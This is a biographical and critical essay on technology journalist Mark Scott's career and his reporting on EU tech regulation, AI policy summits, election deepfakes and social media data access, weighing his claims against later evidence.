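# Mark Scott: from technology journalist to Atlantic Council fellow

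## Early career and reporting for The New York Times

Mark Scott is a journalist and researcher who writes about how governments regulate technology companies, mainly in Europe and between Europe and the United States. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, announced that he joined its Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) as a senior resident fellow in September 2024. The lab studies online manipulation and digital policy. Scott also writes a newsletter, Digital Politics. He was previously chief technology correspondent at Politico and, before that, a reporter for The New York Times and Bloomberg Businessweek.

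Scott's work is useful to readers interested in AI policy mostly because it covers a long period. The European Union wrote its AI law after years of fighting American technology companies over competition, tax and privacy, and many of the same officials and companies took part in both. Scott covered European technology during those fights, and later covered the rules for social media and then for AI. Because AI came late in that sequence, his early work is best read as background to the rest.

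### Degrees and Businessweek

Scott studied international relations and Spanish at St Andrews, in Scotland, and environmental technology at Imperial College London. His Atlantic Council staff biography, *Mark Scott*, lists a master's degree from each but gives no years. His first recorded job was as a London correspondent for Businessweek. The Copenhagen Democracy Summit's speaker profile, also titled *Mark Scott*, lists energy, renewables and climate change among the subjects he has covered, all of which relate to his Imperial degree.

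In *Europe's Carbon-Trading Pioneers* (2008), Scott wrote about the middlemen that had grown up around the EU's Emissions Trading System, which limits the carbon dioxide that power stations and heavy industry may emit. Companies must hold an allowance for every tonne they emit, and those that need more must buy them, while those with allowances to spare can sell them. The European Climate Exchange, a Dutch startup, handled 85% of the trades that went through exchanges. It had reached the market early by using the trading software of an American company, Intercontinental Exchange, which also gave it access to more than 9,000 clients. A British firm, Carbon Capital Markets, bought and sold for small manufacturers that could not trade carbon themselves. Scott put the value of the credits traded each year at an estimated $78.6 billion.

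The article is enthusiastic, and its praise runs ahead of its evidence. Scott reported that an oversupply of allowances had pushed the price almost to nothing in the first phase of the system, which ended in 2007, and that one consultancy thought Europe's emissions had risen by 1.1% the previous year. He also quoted the British steel industry's complaint that carbon costs added 10% to production costs and helped competitors in emerging countries. He nonetheless called the European approach "a global model" and described the trouble as teething problems. (There is a slip in the numbers, too. The article puts trades outside the exchanges at about 800,000 a year, but its own 60–40 split between exchanges and brokers implies about 800 million.)

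Carbon markets developed less smoothly than Scott's sources expected. The recession left industry with a large new surplus of allowances, and prices stayed low for most of the following decade. Analysts told Scott that the United States could approve a federal carbon market soon after the November 2008 election, but the Senate never passed one. Australia, which planned to start its own scheme in 2010, began pricing carbon in 2012 and repealed the policy two years later. The article is still a useful place to begin because it is about whether other governments copy European rules, a question that later came up again with technology law.

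Besides his environmental coverage, Scott (2009) wrote a long Businessweek feature on the Spanish economy, which Spiegel Online republished that April. He argued that the downturn had exposed structural problems that Spain would probably have to fix before growth could return.

### Finance, then technology, at the Times

Scott joined The New York Times as its European finance reporter after the 2008 financial crisis and later became its European technology correspondent, according to Brown University's *Mark Scott*, a profile from a fellowship he held while at Politico. None of the public biographies says what year he arrived or left. The Atlantic Council says he spent "almost a decade" at the newspaper, and Tech Policy Press, where he is a contributing editor, says "nearly a decade".

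The Spanish feature suggests that Scott was still at Businessweek in the spring of 2009. *Mark Scott*, a byline page at The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, lists two finance stories from London, dated February 2012 and September 2013. The page does not mention the Times, and Mark Scott is a common name. But the city and subject match the Times job, and the second story's co-author, Julia Werdigier, also reported for the Times from London. If the bylines are his, Scott had probably joined the Times by early 2012 and was still covering finance in the autumn of 2013.

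When Scott left the Times is less certain. In March 2018 the paper announced that Adam Satariano of Bloomberg would become its London-based technology correspondent (Roush, *NY Times hires Bloomberg's Satariano to cover tech in Europe*, 2018). The announcement does not name a predecessor, but the job it describes is very like Scott's, so he had probably left by then or was about to. If he stayed from the spring of 2009 to March 2018, he was there for just under nine years, so "almost a decade" is either near the upper limit or a generous rounding.

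The two stories in The Tech are examples of his finance reporting. The earlier one dealt with European companies that needed cash when banks were reluctant to lend. The later one reported that American and British authorities had fined ICAP, a British financial firm, a combined $87 million for its part in manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate that banks used to price loans and other contracts worldwide. Cases in which regulators on both sides of the Atlantic pursued the same company would later become familiar in technology too.

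Brown University lists three subjects that Scott covered on the technology beat: Europe's response to the large Silicon Valley companies, its push to regulate the digital world, and the growth of its own technology, media and telecoms businesses. Two disputes from 2016 and 2017 illustrate the first two. The accounts here come from Fortune and Reuters, not from Scott.

In August 2016 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion (about $14 billion) in back taxes from Apple. The Commission reasoned that Ireland had let Apple pay so little tax that the arrangement amounted to an illegal subsidy. Ireland did not want the money, and that December its government accused the Commission of exceeding its powers and interfering in a member state's affairs, as Toh reported in *Ireland Says the EU Overstepped in Its $14 Billion Apple Tax Ruling* (2016).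 The low-tax policy had brought many American companies to Ireland, and the government had more to lose from ending it than it could gain from one payment.

The other was about competition. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion, or $2.7 billion, for favoring its own shopping service in search results. According to Fortune's *Google Hit With Record $2.7 Billion Fine in EU Antitrust Case* (2017), this was more than double the previous record for a single company in an EU antitrust case, a €1.06 billion fine on the chipmaker Intel in 2009. The Commission gave Google 90 days to change its behavior and had two more investigations of the company open. The theory of the case was that most Europeans looked for products through Google, so a price-comparison site that Google placed far down the page lost its visitors, however good it was.

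A lower EU court annulled the Apple decision in 2020 and upheld the Google fine in 2021. A court annulled the Intel fine in 2022. The EU's highest court ruled for the Commission in both the Apple and Google cases on September 10, 2024, a week after Scott had left daily journalism for the Atlantic Council. The Google investigation had begun in 2010, so the company's rivals waited about 14 years for a final answer. That delay did much to persuade European officials that they needed a different kind of law.

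Scott's beat also included politics. The Atlantic Council says he has covered every Western election and referendum since 2016. That claim comes from an employer's announcement and is hardly literal, but it dates the start of his interest in social media and democracy to his years at the Times.

AI was a smaller part of Scott's work at the Times, and Brown University and the Copenhagen Democracy Summit do not list it among the subjects he covered there. The announcement that Roush published in 2018 does mention it. In it, Adrienne Carter, then the paper's deputy business editor, wrote that Europe was "setting the regulatory pace" on large technology companies, and gave privacy rules and antitrust rulings as examples. She mentioned AI separately, alongside 5G and cybersecurity, as a field in which Europe was innovating. The Times then treated AI in Europe as an industry to report on, and associated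 regulation with search engines and social networks. Scott's move to Politico, which has many readers among Brussels officials, put him closer to the people who would soon work on regulating AI.

### The laws and summits that followed

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the EU adopted in 2022, is the most direct descendant of the Google case. It limits how the largest technology companies may use their market power. In a traditional competition case, the Commission must investigate a company's conduct and prove that it harmed competition before it can order a change. The DMA instead sets out in advance what a "gatekeeper" (a company that controls an important route between businesses and their customers) must and must not do. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' products, and the Commission does not have to prove harm each time. In September 2023 the Commission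 named the first six gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and 20% for repeat offenses.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), from the same year, deals with what happens on online platforms. All platforms must tell users why they removed a post or suspended an account. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of its population, have the most duties. They must assess each year whether their services contribute to problems such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections, and then act on what they find. They must also open some of their data to outside researchers. Without such access, regulators have to rely largely on the companies' own accounts of whether the measures work. Data access later became the focus of Scott's research at Brown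 University. National laws and other EU laws, rather than the DSA, generally define which content is illegal.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets duties according to how risky a use or model is. It bans a few uses, such as "social scoring", in which an authority or company rates people on their behavior and treats them badly in unrelated settings. Systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan count as high-risk, and their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Makers of chatbots mostly just have to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine. Most ordinary software that uses AI has few or no new obligations.

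The Commission proposed this structure in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. It fits large language models poorly because the same model can draft a poem or screen job applicants. During the negotiations, legislators therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of these models must document how they built them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law identifies partly by the amount of computation used in training, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report major incidents. The duties take effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays some of them.

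The AI summits are different because nothing that governments agree to at them is binding. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish the conditions under which they would consider a model too dangerous to develop or release. France called the third, in February 2025, the "AI Action Summit" and put much more weight on investment and public benefit. The United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. India held the next, the "AI Impact Summit", in New Delhi in February 2026.

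## Reporting on technology policy and AI for Politico

Scott's public biographies do not give the date he moved from the Times to Politico. He had likely left the Times by March 2018, in which case he probably started at Politico around then and stayed for roughly six years.

As Politico's chief technology correspondent, Scott led its technology coverage, on subjects including competition, privacy, social media's effect on democracy and the rise of AI, according to the Atlantic Council. The Copenhagen Democracy Summit's 2024 profile, *Mark Scott (Moderator)*, describes his beat as "the global collision of technology and politics". He was based in London, but British policy was only part of his work. When Politico set up a British technology policy team in February 2023, Press Gazette named three other journalists as its staff and listed Scott among the colleagues who would support it.

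### Digital Bridge

Scott also wrote Digital Bridge, a weekly newsletter about technology policy on both sides of the Atlantic. Politico advertised it as being for "global technology elites and political influencers", presumably officials, lobbyists and company staff who needed to know what the other side was planning. Editions usually had three main items, which were listed in the title, as in "EU-US digital reset — Washington does antitrust — Biden vs. Putin". That edition probably dates from June 2021, when President Biden met EU leaders and then the Russian president in the same week.

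Posts on Friendica, an open-source social network, list several more editions with short summaries in Italian. Recurring subjects include antitrust, Russian propaganda and the movement of personal data between Europe and the United States. Data transfers kept coming up because the issue took years to settle. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the agreement that let thousands of companies send Europeans' data to America, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The replacement did not take effect until July 2023.

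Scott also covered new Dutch export controls on chipmaking equipment. The government did not mention China when it announced them, although China was the obvious target. In the same edition, Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, argued against weakening encryption. Britain's Parliament was then debating what became the Online Safety Act, and WhatsApp feared that the law would force it to scan private messages.

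AI appeared in these titles before the ChatGPT boom was far along, but as one item among several. An edition on EU-US relations, for example, listed "Responsible AI" third.

### ChatGPT and the harms that came before it

In the edition titled "AI reality check", Scott argued that the mania over ChatGPT was overshadowing the need to deal with AI problems that can harm society. He probably published it in the spring of 2023, because another item covered a dispute between Washington and Brussels over critical raw materials, such as the minerals in batteries, and the two sides opened talks on these in March 2023.

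Many people were having the same argument that spring. In March, Elon Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. Critics answered that the letter focused on hypothetical future systems and neglected the people existing software was hurting. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good example of such harm, which didn't require a chatbot or even a very sophisticated program. The country's tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the software that scored their claims treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

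The weak point in Scott's argument is its assumption that attention to ChatGPT must come at the expense of attention to benefits software. When European legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, they kept the rules for high-risk uses, which include software that decides on public benefits. The Digital Omnibus lends Scott's worry some support, since its main delays to the AI Act fall on those older, high-risk uses. But the Commission justified the delays by citing late technical standards and the burden on business, so it is hard to blame them on excitement about chatbots.

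### Who would write the rules

In March 2024, Scott, Gian Volpicelli, Mohar Chatterjee, Vincent Manancourt and others published *Inside the shadowy global battle to tame the world's most dangerous technology*, which investigated how governments and companies were competing to set rules for AI.

The contest was well advanced by then. The EU wanted binding law, and its Parliament approved the AI Act that same month. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy had made a late attempt to replace the act's binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct that companies would write for themselves. France and Germany had young AI companies that they hoped would catch up with the Americans.

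The United States preferred to move faster and legislate less. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. On the same day, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Britain used the first AI summit to claim a role as the place where governments discussed extreme risks. China, which already had binding rules for public chatbots, promoted an initiative abroad that stressed every country's equal right to develop AI, a message aimed at the many governments outside both the EU and the G7.

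Companies disagreed too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Meta, which let outsiders download its models, had much to lose from licensing. A large laboratory could afford a license that would be a serious obstacle for a small one, so a company could sincerely favor safety rules and still expect to gain from them.

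The investigation's title, which calls AI "the world's most dangerous technology", fits awkwardly with "AI reality check" because it encourages the kind of attention Scott had complained about a year earlier. The title is weak evidence of his own views, since several reporters worked on the article and editors usually write headlines. The contest did not produce a common set of rules. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and the G7 code remained voluntary, which left the EU with the most extensive binding law among the Western participants.

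### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

About 4 billion people in more than 60 countries could vote in 2024, according to The Strategist's *AI disinformation*, just as tools for making fake images, video and sound came into wide use. Scott was one of the reporters on *Bots and Ballots*, a series Politico published on the subject that year. *Politico examines AI's democratic impact through Bots and Ballots* (Duque, 2025) describes two of the articles. One looked at how election officials, civil society groups and fact-checkers were coping now that anyone could make a decent fake with a few clicks. The other examined how technology companies used marketing and lobbying to present themselves as responsible.

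The reporters were right that fakes had become easy to make, but most later research suggests that fakes had very little effect on elections in 2024.

Simon and Altay (2025) give the fullest explanation in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. For AI-made falsehoods to sway an election, AI has to help people who lie more than it helps people who publish reliable information. The falsehoods then have to reach voters and persuade them. Simon and Altay accept the first step for the sake of argument and argue that the second is the main obstacle. Voters already see more political material during a campaign than they can take in, and most rely on a few sources they trust, so even a realistic video from an unknown account is unlikely to reach many of them.

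Even well-funded campaigns struggle to persuade voters. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 American field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. In another trial, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. Much of this evidence comes from the United States, where party loyalty is unusually strong. A small effect could still matter in a close race.

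Realism may not add much either. People who want to mislead voters can slow down a genuine video or put a false caption on an old photograph, and supporters who like the story seldom demand anything more convincing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* supports this view. About half of the cases involved no intent to deceive, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

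Simon and Altay are less dismissive of chatbots. In experiments they cite, conversations with language models reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and their concerns about the HPV vaccine. But the experimenters paid people to take part, whereas a campaign would have to find voters willing to talk to its chatbot. The experiments also used models that are now old, so they are a poor guide to how persuasive current models could be.

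National evidence is more mixed. The Strategist's article, by researchers who studied AI disinformation around Britain's July 2024 election, was partly reassuring but also warned about longer-term damage to democracy. Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025 was a harder test. Newsday reported that campaigns attributed to Russia were using websites that imitated Western news organizations and AI bots that flooded comment sections. Context.ro's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections* identified 128 TikTok accounts that posted almost only AI-generated clips. It started from a report by the DFRLab, where Scott was by then a fellow. The governing pro-European party, the main target, kept its majority. The campaign may have had no effect, or it may have reduced the party's vote by too little to end that majority.

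Moldova also shows a gap in the most common legal response to deceptive AI content in election campaigns. More than two dozen American states have passed laws on such content, but most only require political actors to disclose their use of AI, as The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) points out. An identifiable candidate may comply, but the anonymous operator of 128 TikTok accounts will not.

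Scott has since been modest about the election series. He wrote in *The Fake News Factory*, a mid-2025 newsletter, that he had planned a wider account of the digital tactics politicians use to win elections, from Pakistan to the United States, and that the AI package was the best he had managed.

### Brazil and the Brown fellowship

Some of Scott's social media reporting covered campaigns that hardly needed AI. On January 8, 2023, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, who had lost Brazil's presidential election the previous October, stormed the Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace in Brasília. That month, Scott published an analysis of the online messaging that preceded the violence.

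Very little of that messaging was secret. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that calls for a final push to overturn the election had flooded social media and private messaging networks beforehand, and that the authorities had apparently missed or ignored them. Most of the chatter referred to the gathering as "Selma's party", a play on *selva*, a Brazilian military battle cry. The pun might have fooled an automatic filter, but human readers could easily understand it. YouTube livestreams of the riot drew hundreds of thousands of views before a judge ordered platforms to remove such material.

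Posts like these show that people organized in the open, but not how many saw a call to action because a platform recommended it, or how many would have gone to Brasília anyway. Only the platforms have most of the data needed to answer these questions, and around this time they were making it harder to get. Twitter announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to the interface researchers had used to collect posts, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, in August 2024.

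While working at Politico, Scott also held a visiting fellowship on data access at Brown University's Information Futures Lab. It lasted a year and a half, according to Tech Policy Press. The DSA had given researchers a right to data but left much of the practical detail open. Researchers can ask large platforms for material that is already public. For internal data, they must first convince a national regulator that they are independent, can keep the data secure and need it to study risks to society. When Scott began the fellowship, the Commission had not yet written the detailed rules for requesting internal data.

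Scott interviewed more than 50 people in North America, Europe and Australia, including public health officials, policymakers, academics, campaigners and technology executives. He wanted to know what kinds of data each group needed and how platforms could practically provide them. For instance, a health agency tracking vaccine rumors may need quick figures on what is spreading, while an academic studying polarization may need years of records about what individual users saw. The second request poses a much greater privacy risk, so one set of access rules is unlikely to suit both.

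Brown University says that, besides doing research during the fellowship, Scott advised regulators, policymakers and outside groups on improving access, and helped develop partnerships to put the EU's rules into practice. The university doesn't name the regulators. It lists two Politico newsletters that drew on the work, "Global Twitter" and "I have a plan to fix social media".

Scott was covering the DSA for Politico while advising people on how to apply it, which was unusual because journalists generally keep more distance from the policies they write about. Brown listed Scott's Politico job on the fellowship page, so he was not hiding the connection. Still, his writing on data access from this period is better read as the work of a participant, with a participant's knowledge and commitments.

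The Public Data Lab, a network that uses digital data to study public problems, lists Scott on the project "Investigating Infodemic". By September 2024 he was also a research fellow at the Hertie School's Centre for Digital Governance in Berlin and an adviser to RegulAIte, a University of Amsterdam project on AI policymaking.

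## The Digital Politics newsletter and the Atlantic Council fellowship

Scott left Politico for several jobs at once. He started his own newsletter, Digital Politics, in about August 2024 and joined the Atlantic Council on September 2. He has continued both since then and added other part-time and advisory roles.

At the Atlantic Council, Scott is a senior resident fellow in the DFRLab's Democracy + Tech Initiative, which promotes technology policies that support open societies. The Council hired him mostly to work on platforms, by comparing how countries regulate technology, especially through the DSA and the DMA, and studying how to make platforms more transparent. It also expected him to "inform best practices for AI governance" and help countries write digital policies based on democratic values.

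His research fellowship at the Hertie School is a separate post. The two titles are easy to confuse, and the author's note on Scott's *What Is Social Media Doing to Democracy* calls him a "senior research fellow" at Hertie. He appears to still hold both posts. His undated Atlantic Council profile lists them, and Columbia World Projects, a Columbia University program that brings researchers and policymakers together, listed him as an Atlantic Council speaker for a June 2026 webinar.

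### The newsletter

Paying subscribers receive Digital Politics at least once a week, and everyone else gets one edition a month. In *Digital Politics at 100*, Scott (2026) marked the hundredth edition in June 2026 by offering subscriptions at $80 a year. By then he had written just under 260,000 words in 22 months, or about 2,600 words an edition. At one free edition a month, roughly four in five editions were for paying subscribers only.

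A free edition usually has a few short essays, a chart and a reading list. The subjects are much the same as in Digital Bridge, but Scott now writes in the first person and openly argues for his positions.

In the hundredth edition, he listed five things he had got wrong. In three of them, he had expected too much of governments. He had predicted a "digital Cold War" in which Washington took a consistently hard line on Chinese technology, but found American policy too incoherent for that. He had also thought that politicians would look at the evidence before banning children from social media, and that Britain might act on his suggestions for using its freedom from EU rules. These errors are fairly comfortable for a commentator to admit, since they reflect worse on the politicians than on him. On AI regulation, he had focused too much on Western capitals. His correction on Romania is the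 most useful for judging his work, because he had misjudged the facts of a case.

### The data access report

Scott's largest project in this period was on the same subject as his Brown fellowship. *Building Capacity for Data Access, Analysis + Accountability* (Scott, Stockmann and colleagues, 2025) describes what stops outsiders from studying social media platforms and what funders could do about it. Columbia World Projects and Hertie's Centre for Digital Governance published the report in October 2025, with support from the Knight Foundation, an American charity.

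The report drew on a year of work with more than 120 experts from the United States and Europe, including regulators, academics, campaigners and organizations that run data archives. Its five main meetings took place between November 2024 and May 2025 under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule probably made regulators more candid, but it also prevents readers from knowing whose view a recommendation reflects, and some participants run the kind of archive that the report recommends funding.

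In October 2025, neither of the DSA's two routes to data worked well. Those who wanted public data had to apply to each company separately, on forms that required different information. The Commission had published its detailed rules for internal data only that July, and Scott and colleagues did not expect many approvals before mid-2026.

Outside the EU, researchers mostly depended on the companies' goodwill or collected data themselves. They can use software to copy public posts automatically, which is known as scraping, or ask users to donate their own records. Most platforms restrict both methods in their terms of service, and X and Meta have sued over scraping. A university team studying hate speech therefore runs a legal risk when it uses the same technique as a company collecting posts to train an AI model. In practice, access went to a few groups with money, technical skill or contacts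 at the platforms.

Scott and colleagues made 13 recommendations, each with a price band, a time frame and a suggested type of funder. Eleven are cheap, including standard privacy paperwork, training for newcomers, a legal fund for researchers sued by companies, and staff exchanges between research groups and regulators. Going by the price bands, these eleven would cost between $0.7 million and $1.9 million in total.

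The other two recommendations are in the top band, "$500K+". One is for public research grants. The other is for shared infrastructure to collect and store platform data, which would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, guaranteed for three to five years, and account for almost all the money in the plan. The participants regarded this infrastructure as the foundation for everything else. The report describes what researchers lack, but it does not rank the recommendations or choose among the existing archives, so a funder might still not know what to pay for first.

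Central storage also creates a privacy risk, because a single breach could expose many people. The participants thought this less dangerous than leaving security to each research group. That is plausible, since many groups cannot afford good security, but it is the participants' judgment, and the report contains no measurements comparing the two approaches.

Columbia World Projects quoted Scott as saying that funders had a "critical window" of six to 12 months, which ended in October 2026. Regulators became more active during that period. The day after the report came out, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers. Scott had expected a decision on X by September. Even so, Columbia called access "increasingly restricted"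 in its description of the June 2026 webinar.

### Policy without evidence

Scott's broader reason for working on data access was an "underlying thesis", which he described in *Looking beyond the AI hype*, that much or all digital policymaking "is done in a vacuum without quantifiable evidence". The edition reproduced his Tech Policy Press article *The Case for Supporting Social Media Data Access*, in which he compared the problem to medicine, where nobody can diagnose an illness without first identifying the symptoms.

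The thesis is convincing about social media because the companies hold most of the records of what people saw, as with the posts before the Brasília riot. Surveys and experiments can fill some of the gap, but people are bad at remembering what they scrolled past.

Scott's correction on social media bans gives good reason to doubt that better evidence would lead to better policy. He thought there was almost no evidence that bans worked, and he expected governments to read the existing research or at least wait for results from Australia, whose ban for under-16s took effect in December 2025. Several went ahead with their own plans anyway. Scott concluded that evidence stops mattering once parents are frightened and platforms have lost their credibility. If he is right, data access would help officials who want to know whether a policy works, but it would have little effect on those who have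 already promised it to voters.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate few people had expected to do well, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024. His campaign had relied heavily on TikTok. On December 6, two days before the second round was due, the country's constitutional court annulled the vote. The Commission opened a DSA investigation into TikTok later that month.

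By his own later account, Scott argued at the time that Romanian and EU officials had gone too far in accusing social media of swaying the result, and that nobody had proved a direct Russian role. He still held the first view the following year, when *Platform governance* (Scott, 2025) described the response to the election as an "often kneejerk reaction" by politicians who were using platform rules for purposes they were not meant to serve.

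In June 2026 he wrote that he had been wrong "to a degree". TikTok had disclosed a network of 27,200 accounts that mass-posted comments to promote Georgescu and a far-right party. The network worked through a middleman that sold fake engagement. Scott also cited declassified Romanian intelligence documents about accounts that had been dormant for years before becoming very active in the weeks before the vote. The documents, he said, blamed a foreign state without naming Russia. He now accepted that the covert operation was more sophisticated than he had thought and probably had ties to the Kremlin.

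TikTok's disclosure shows that someone ran a large covert campaign, but a seller of fake engagement can have any sort of customer, so the figure of 27,200 is weak evidence that Russia was behind it. The case for Russian involvement rests more on the intelligence documents, which Romania's president declassified on December 4, 2024, before the court's ruling. Those documents were probably available to Scott when he first wrote, so the error was one of judgment as well as timing.

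Scott was right not to concede that TikTok decided the election, because a count of accounts does not show how many voters saw the comments or changed their minds. The Commission had still published no assessment about 18 months after the vote. Scott changed his mind because of a number that came from TikTok itself, and outsiders had little means of checking it. The case is a strong example of what he means by policy without evidence, but the same lack of evidence should have made him more cautious about dismissing the accusations.

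He also still says the EU used the DSA incorrectly in Romania, which seems too strong. The law cannot settle whether an election was valid, though some politicians talked as if it could. But it does cover election risks, so investigating how TikTok had handled them was an ordinary use of it.

### Tech Policy Press and Ofcom

Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication about technology and democracy, made Scott a part-time contributing editor in February 2025. He advises on what it should cover, helps find new contributors and writes analysis.

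His most official role was at Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act. In April 2025, Ofcom named him one of five new members of its Online Information Advisory Committee (Ofcom, 2025). The committee was created by a section of the act, *Advisory committee on disinformation and misinformation*, to advise Ofcom on how platforms should deal with false information and when to demand information from them about it. It cannot order a platform to do anything. Its first advice, which Ofcom's board discussed in November 2025, was about financial harm online.

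The April 2025 version of Ofcom's *Online Information Advisory Committee* (2024) lists Scott's term as running until April 30, 2028, but he seems to have left early. A later version omits him but still lists the four members who joined with him, and Ofcom's *Register of disclosable interests* (2024), updated on November 19, 2026, lists six committee members, not including Scott. Neither gives a date or reason.

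In mid-2025 Scott also joined a yearlong taskforce on how Britain should implement its planned data access rules. This was probably the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, supported by UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body. If so, Scott was taking part in a project that the Columbia and Hertie report, of which he was lead author, cites as a good example.

### Independence

Scott comments on regulators he has advised, and his main employer depends on donors. Either could influence what he writes.

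Ofcom's rules deal with part of the first problem. Its *Code of Conduct for Advisory Committees* (2025) bars members from working for companies that Ofcom regulates and requires them to declare their interests and keep Ofcom's information confidential. Members may write blogs and columns in a personal capacity, but they should avoid commenting on Ofcom policy. Frequently giving opinions on public controversies is incompatible with membership if it might seem to affect the committee's advice.

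A weekly newsletter on technology regulation is bound to come close to that line. In the *Platform governance* edition, Scott told readers that he sat on a board advising Ofcom, the British regulator, and was writing in a personal capacity. He then called existing platform rules "mostly failing" and criticized age verification, some weeks before Ofcom began to enforce age checks on pornography sites. The disclosure was clear and well placed, and his seat on the board did not stop him from criticizing the rules. However, he usually complains that regulators have too few staff and too little power, and few regulators would object to that criticism. He is much harder on politicians. Connecting any of this with his departure from the committee would be a guess.

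The Atlantic Council publishes a list of its donors, grouped by the size of their gifts. Its policy on intellectual independence makes authors responsible for their conclusions and gives donors no say in them. These protections are reasonable but incomplete. A list for the whole institution does not show who pays for a particular fellow's work, and a donor can influence which subjects a think tank studies without affecting its conclusions. The Council has taken money from governments and from technology companies, including Facebook, which became a partner of the DFRLab in 2018. Participants in Scott's workshops worried that these two kinds of funding could compromise researchers.

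Scott's work shows little sign of bias toward Facebook's owner, Meta. He has criticized the company for closing CrowdTangle and for limiting researchers' access to data. His usual rule of not discussing his day job in the newsletter keeps him from advertising his employer. But the job and the newsletter cover the same subjects, so readers would benefit from knowing where they overlap.

A more likely source of bias is the people he works with. Scott belonged to the expert group behind the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025), on which platform data should be public. Another member, LK Seiling, was from the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, whose work the Columbia and Hertie report says needs continued funding. Scott and Seiling's *In Critical Condition* (2025), published a few weeks after that report, argues for data access. Scott knows the field well because he works in it,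 but that also makes him unlikely to be the best judge of how much money it should get. Someone with less at stake should also assess the platforms' main objection, that outside access puts users' privacy and the companies' own secrets at risk.

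## Views on AI regulation and AI risk

Scott writes about AI mainly as a political subject. He covers who wants rules, who no longer wants them and what they want instead. He has published much less about what the technology can do or how dangerous it could become. His accounts of governments' intentions have mostly proved accurate. His views on AI risk are weaker because he has stated them in passing, with little argument.

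### From safety to competition

The DFRLab published Scott's analysis of the Paris summit, *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), on the day the summit closed. Scott argued that governments, which had mostly discussed safety at Bletchley Park, had turned "almost exclusively" to competition in Paris.

Scott drew much of his evidence from what leaders said there. JD Vance, the US vice president, said that America led the world in AI and planned to keep its lead. President Macron of France promised that Europe would simplify its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, announced €50 billion in public money for AI infrastructure, and companies said they would invest another €150 billion over five years. Scott added that President Trump had just canceled Biden's order on AI safety.

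Speeches and spending pledges are good evidence of what leaders wanted to be seen doing, especially at a summit that France had designed around investment, but they are weaker evidence about the law. The AI Act's first bans had taken effect nine days earlier, and Scott described even these incorrectly. He wrote that the act bans "high-risk" uses, but it allows them under conditions. He also exaggerated how much had changed. France and Germany were already trying to protect their own AI companies from the act in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit.

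In *A game plan for middle powers* (March 2025), Scott argued that Britain had followed the United States at the last minute in refusing to sign the closing statement, and had damaged its reputation for little gain. The British government said it refused because the text was too vague on global governance and national security.

The next summit, in New Delhi, supported his main point. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) found that it had moved the agenda from safety toward the spread of AI and economic development, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a similar shift from existential risk at Bletchley Park to "real-world impact" in Delhi. Scott called the summit "more trade show than policymaking", a verdict he repeated in *Postcard from Brussels*. But BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* quoted Mark Brakel of the Future of Life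 Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks, as saying that people in the corridors discussed loss of control and other risks "with greater urgency than ever". None of those discussions made it into the official outcome.

### The retreat from rules

In May 2025 Scott applied his argument about summits to legislation. In his summary of *A shift away from AI rulemaking*, an edition of Digital Politics for paying subscribers, he wrote that the drive to regulate AI had given way to a wish to use it for "economic benefit and national security". In another edition that month he wrote that Europe and the United States were making it easier for AI companies to operate without oversight.

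The next free edition, in June, included a timeline of the world's AI laws by Sacha Alanoca and other researchers at Stanford and Harvard. It uses different colors for voluntary rules, proposed binding laws, enacted laws and revoked laws. Scott pointed to a steady stream of measures until 2025, when most of the new ones were White House executive orders, including one that revoked earlier safeguards.

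A timeline like this can show how often governments acted, but not reliably how strict the rules were. It also covered less than half of 2025, so it missed the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began that August, and a California law adopted in September that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Scott was right about Washington and Brussels, but the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, was getting new binding rules from one of its states.

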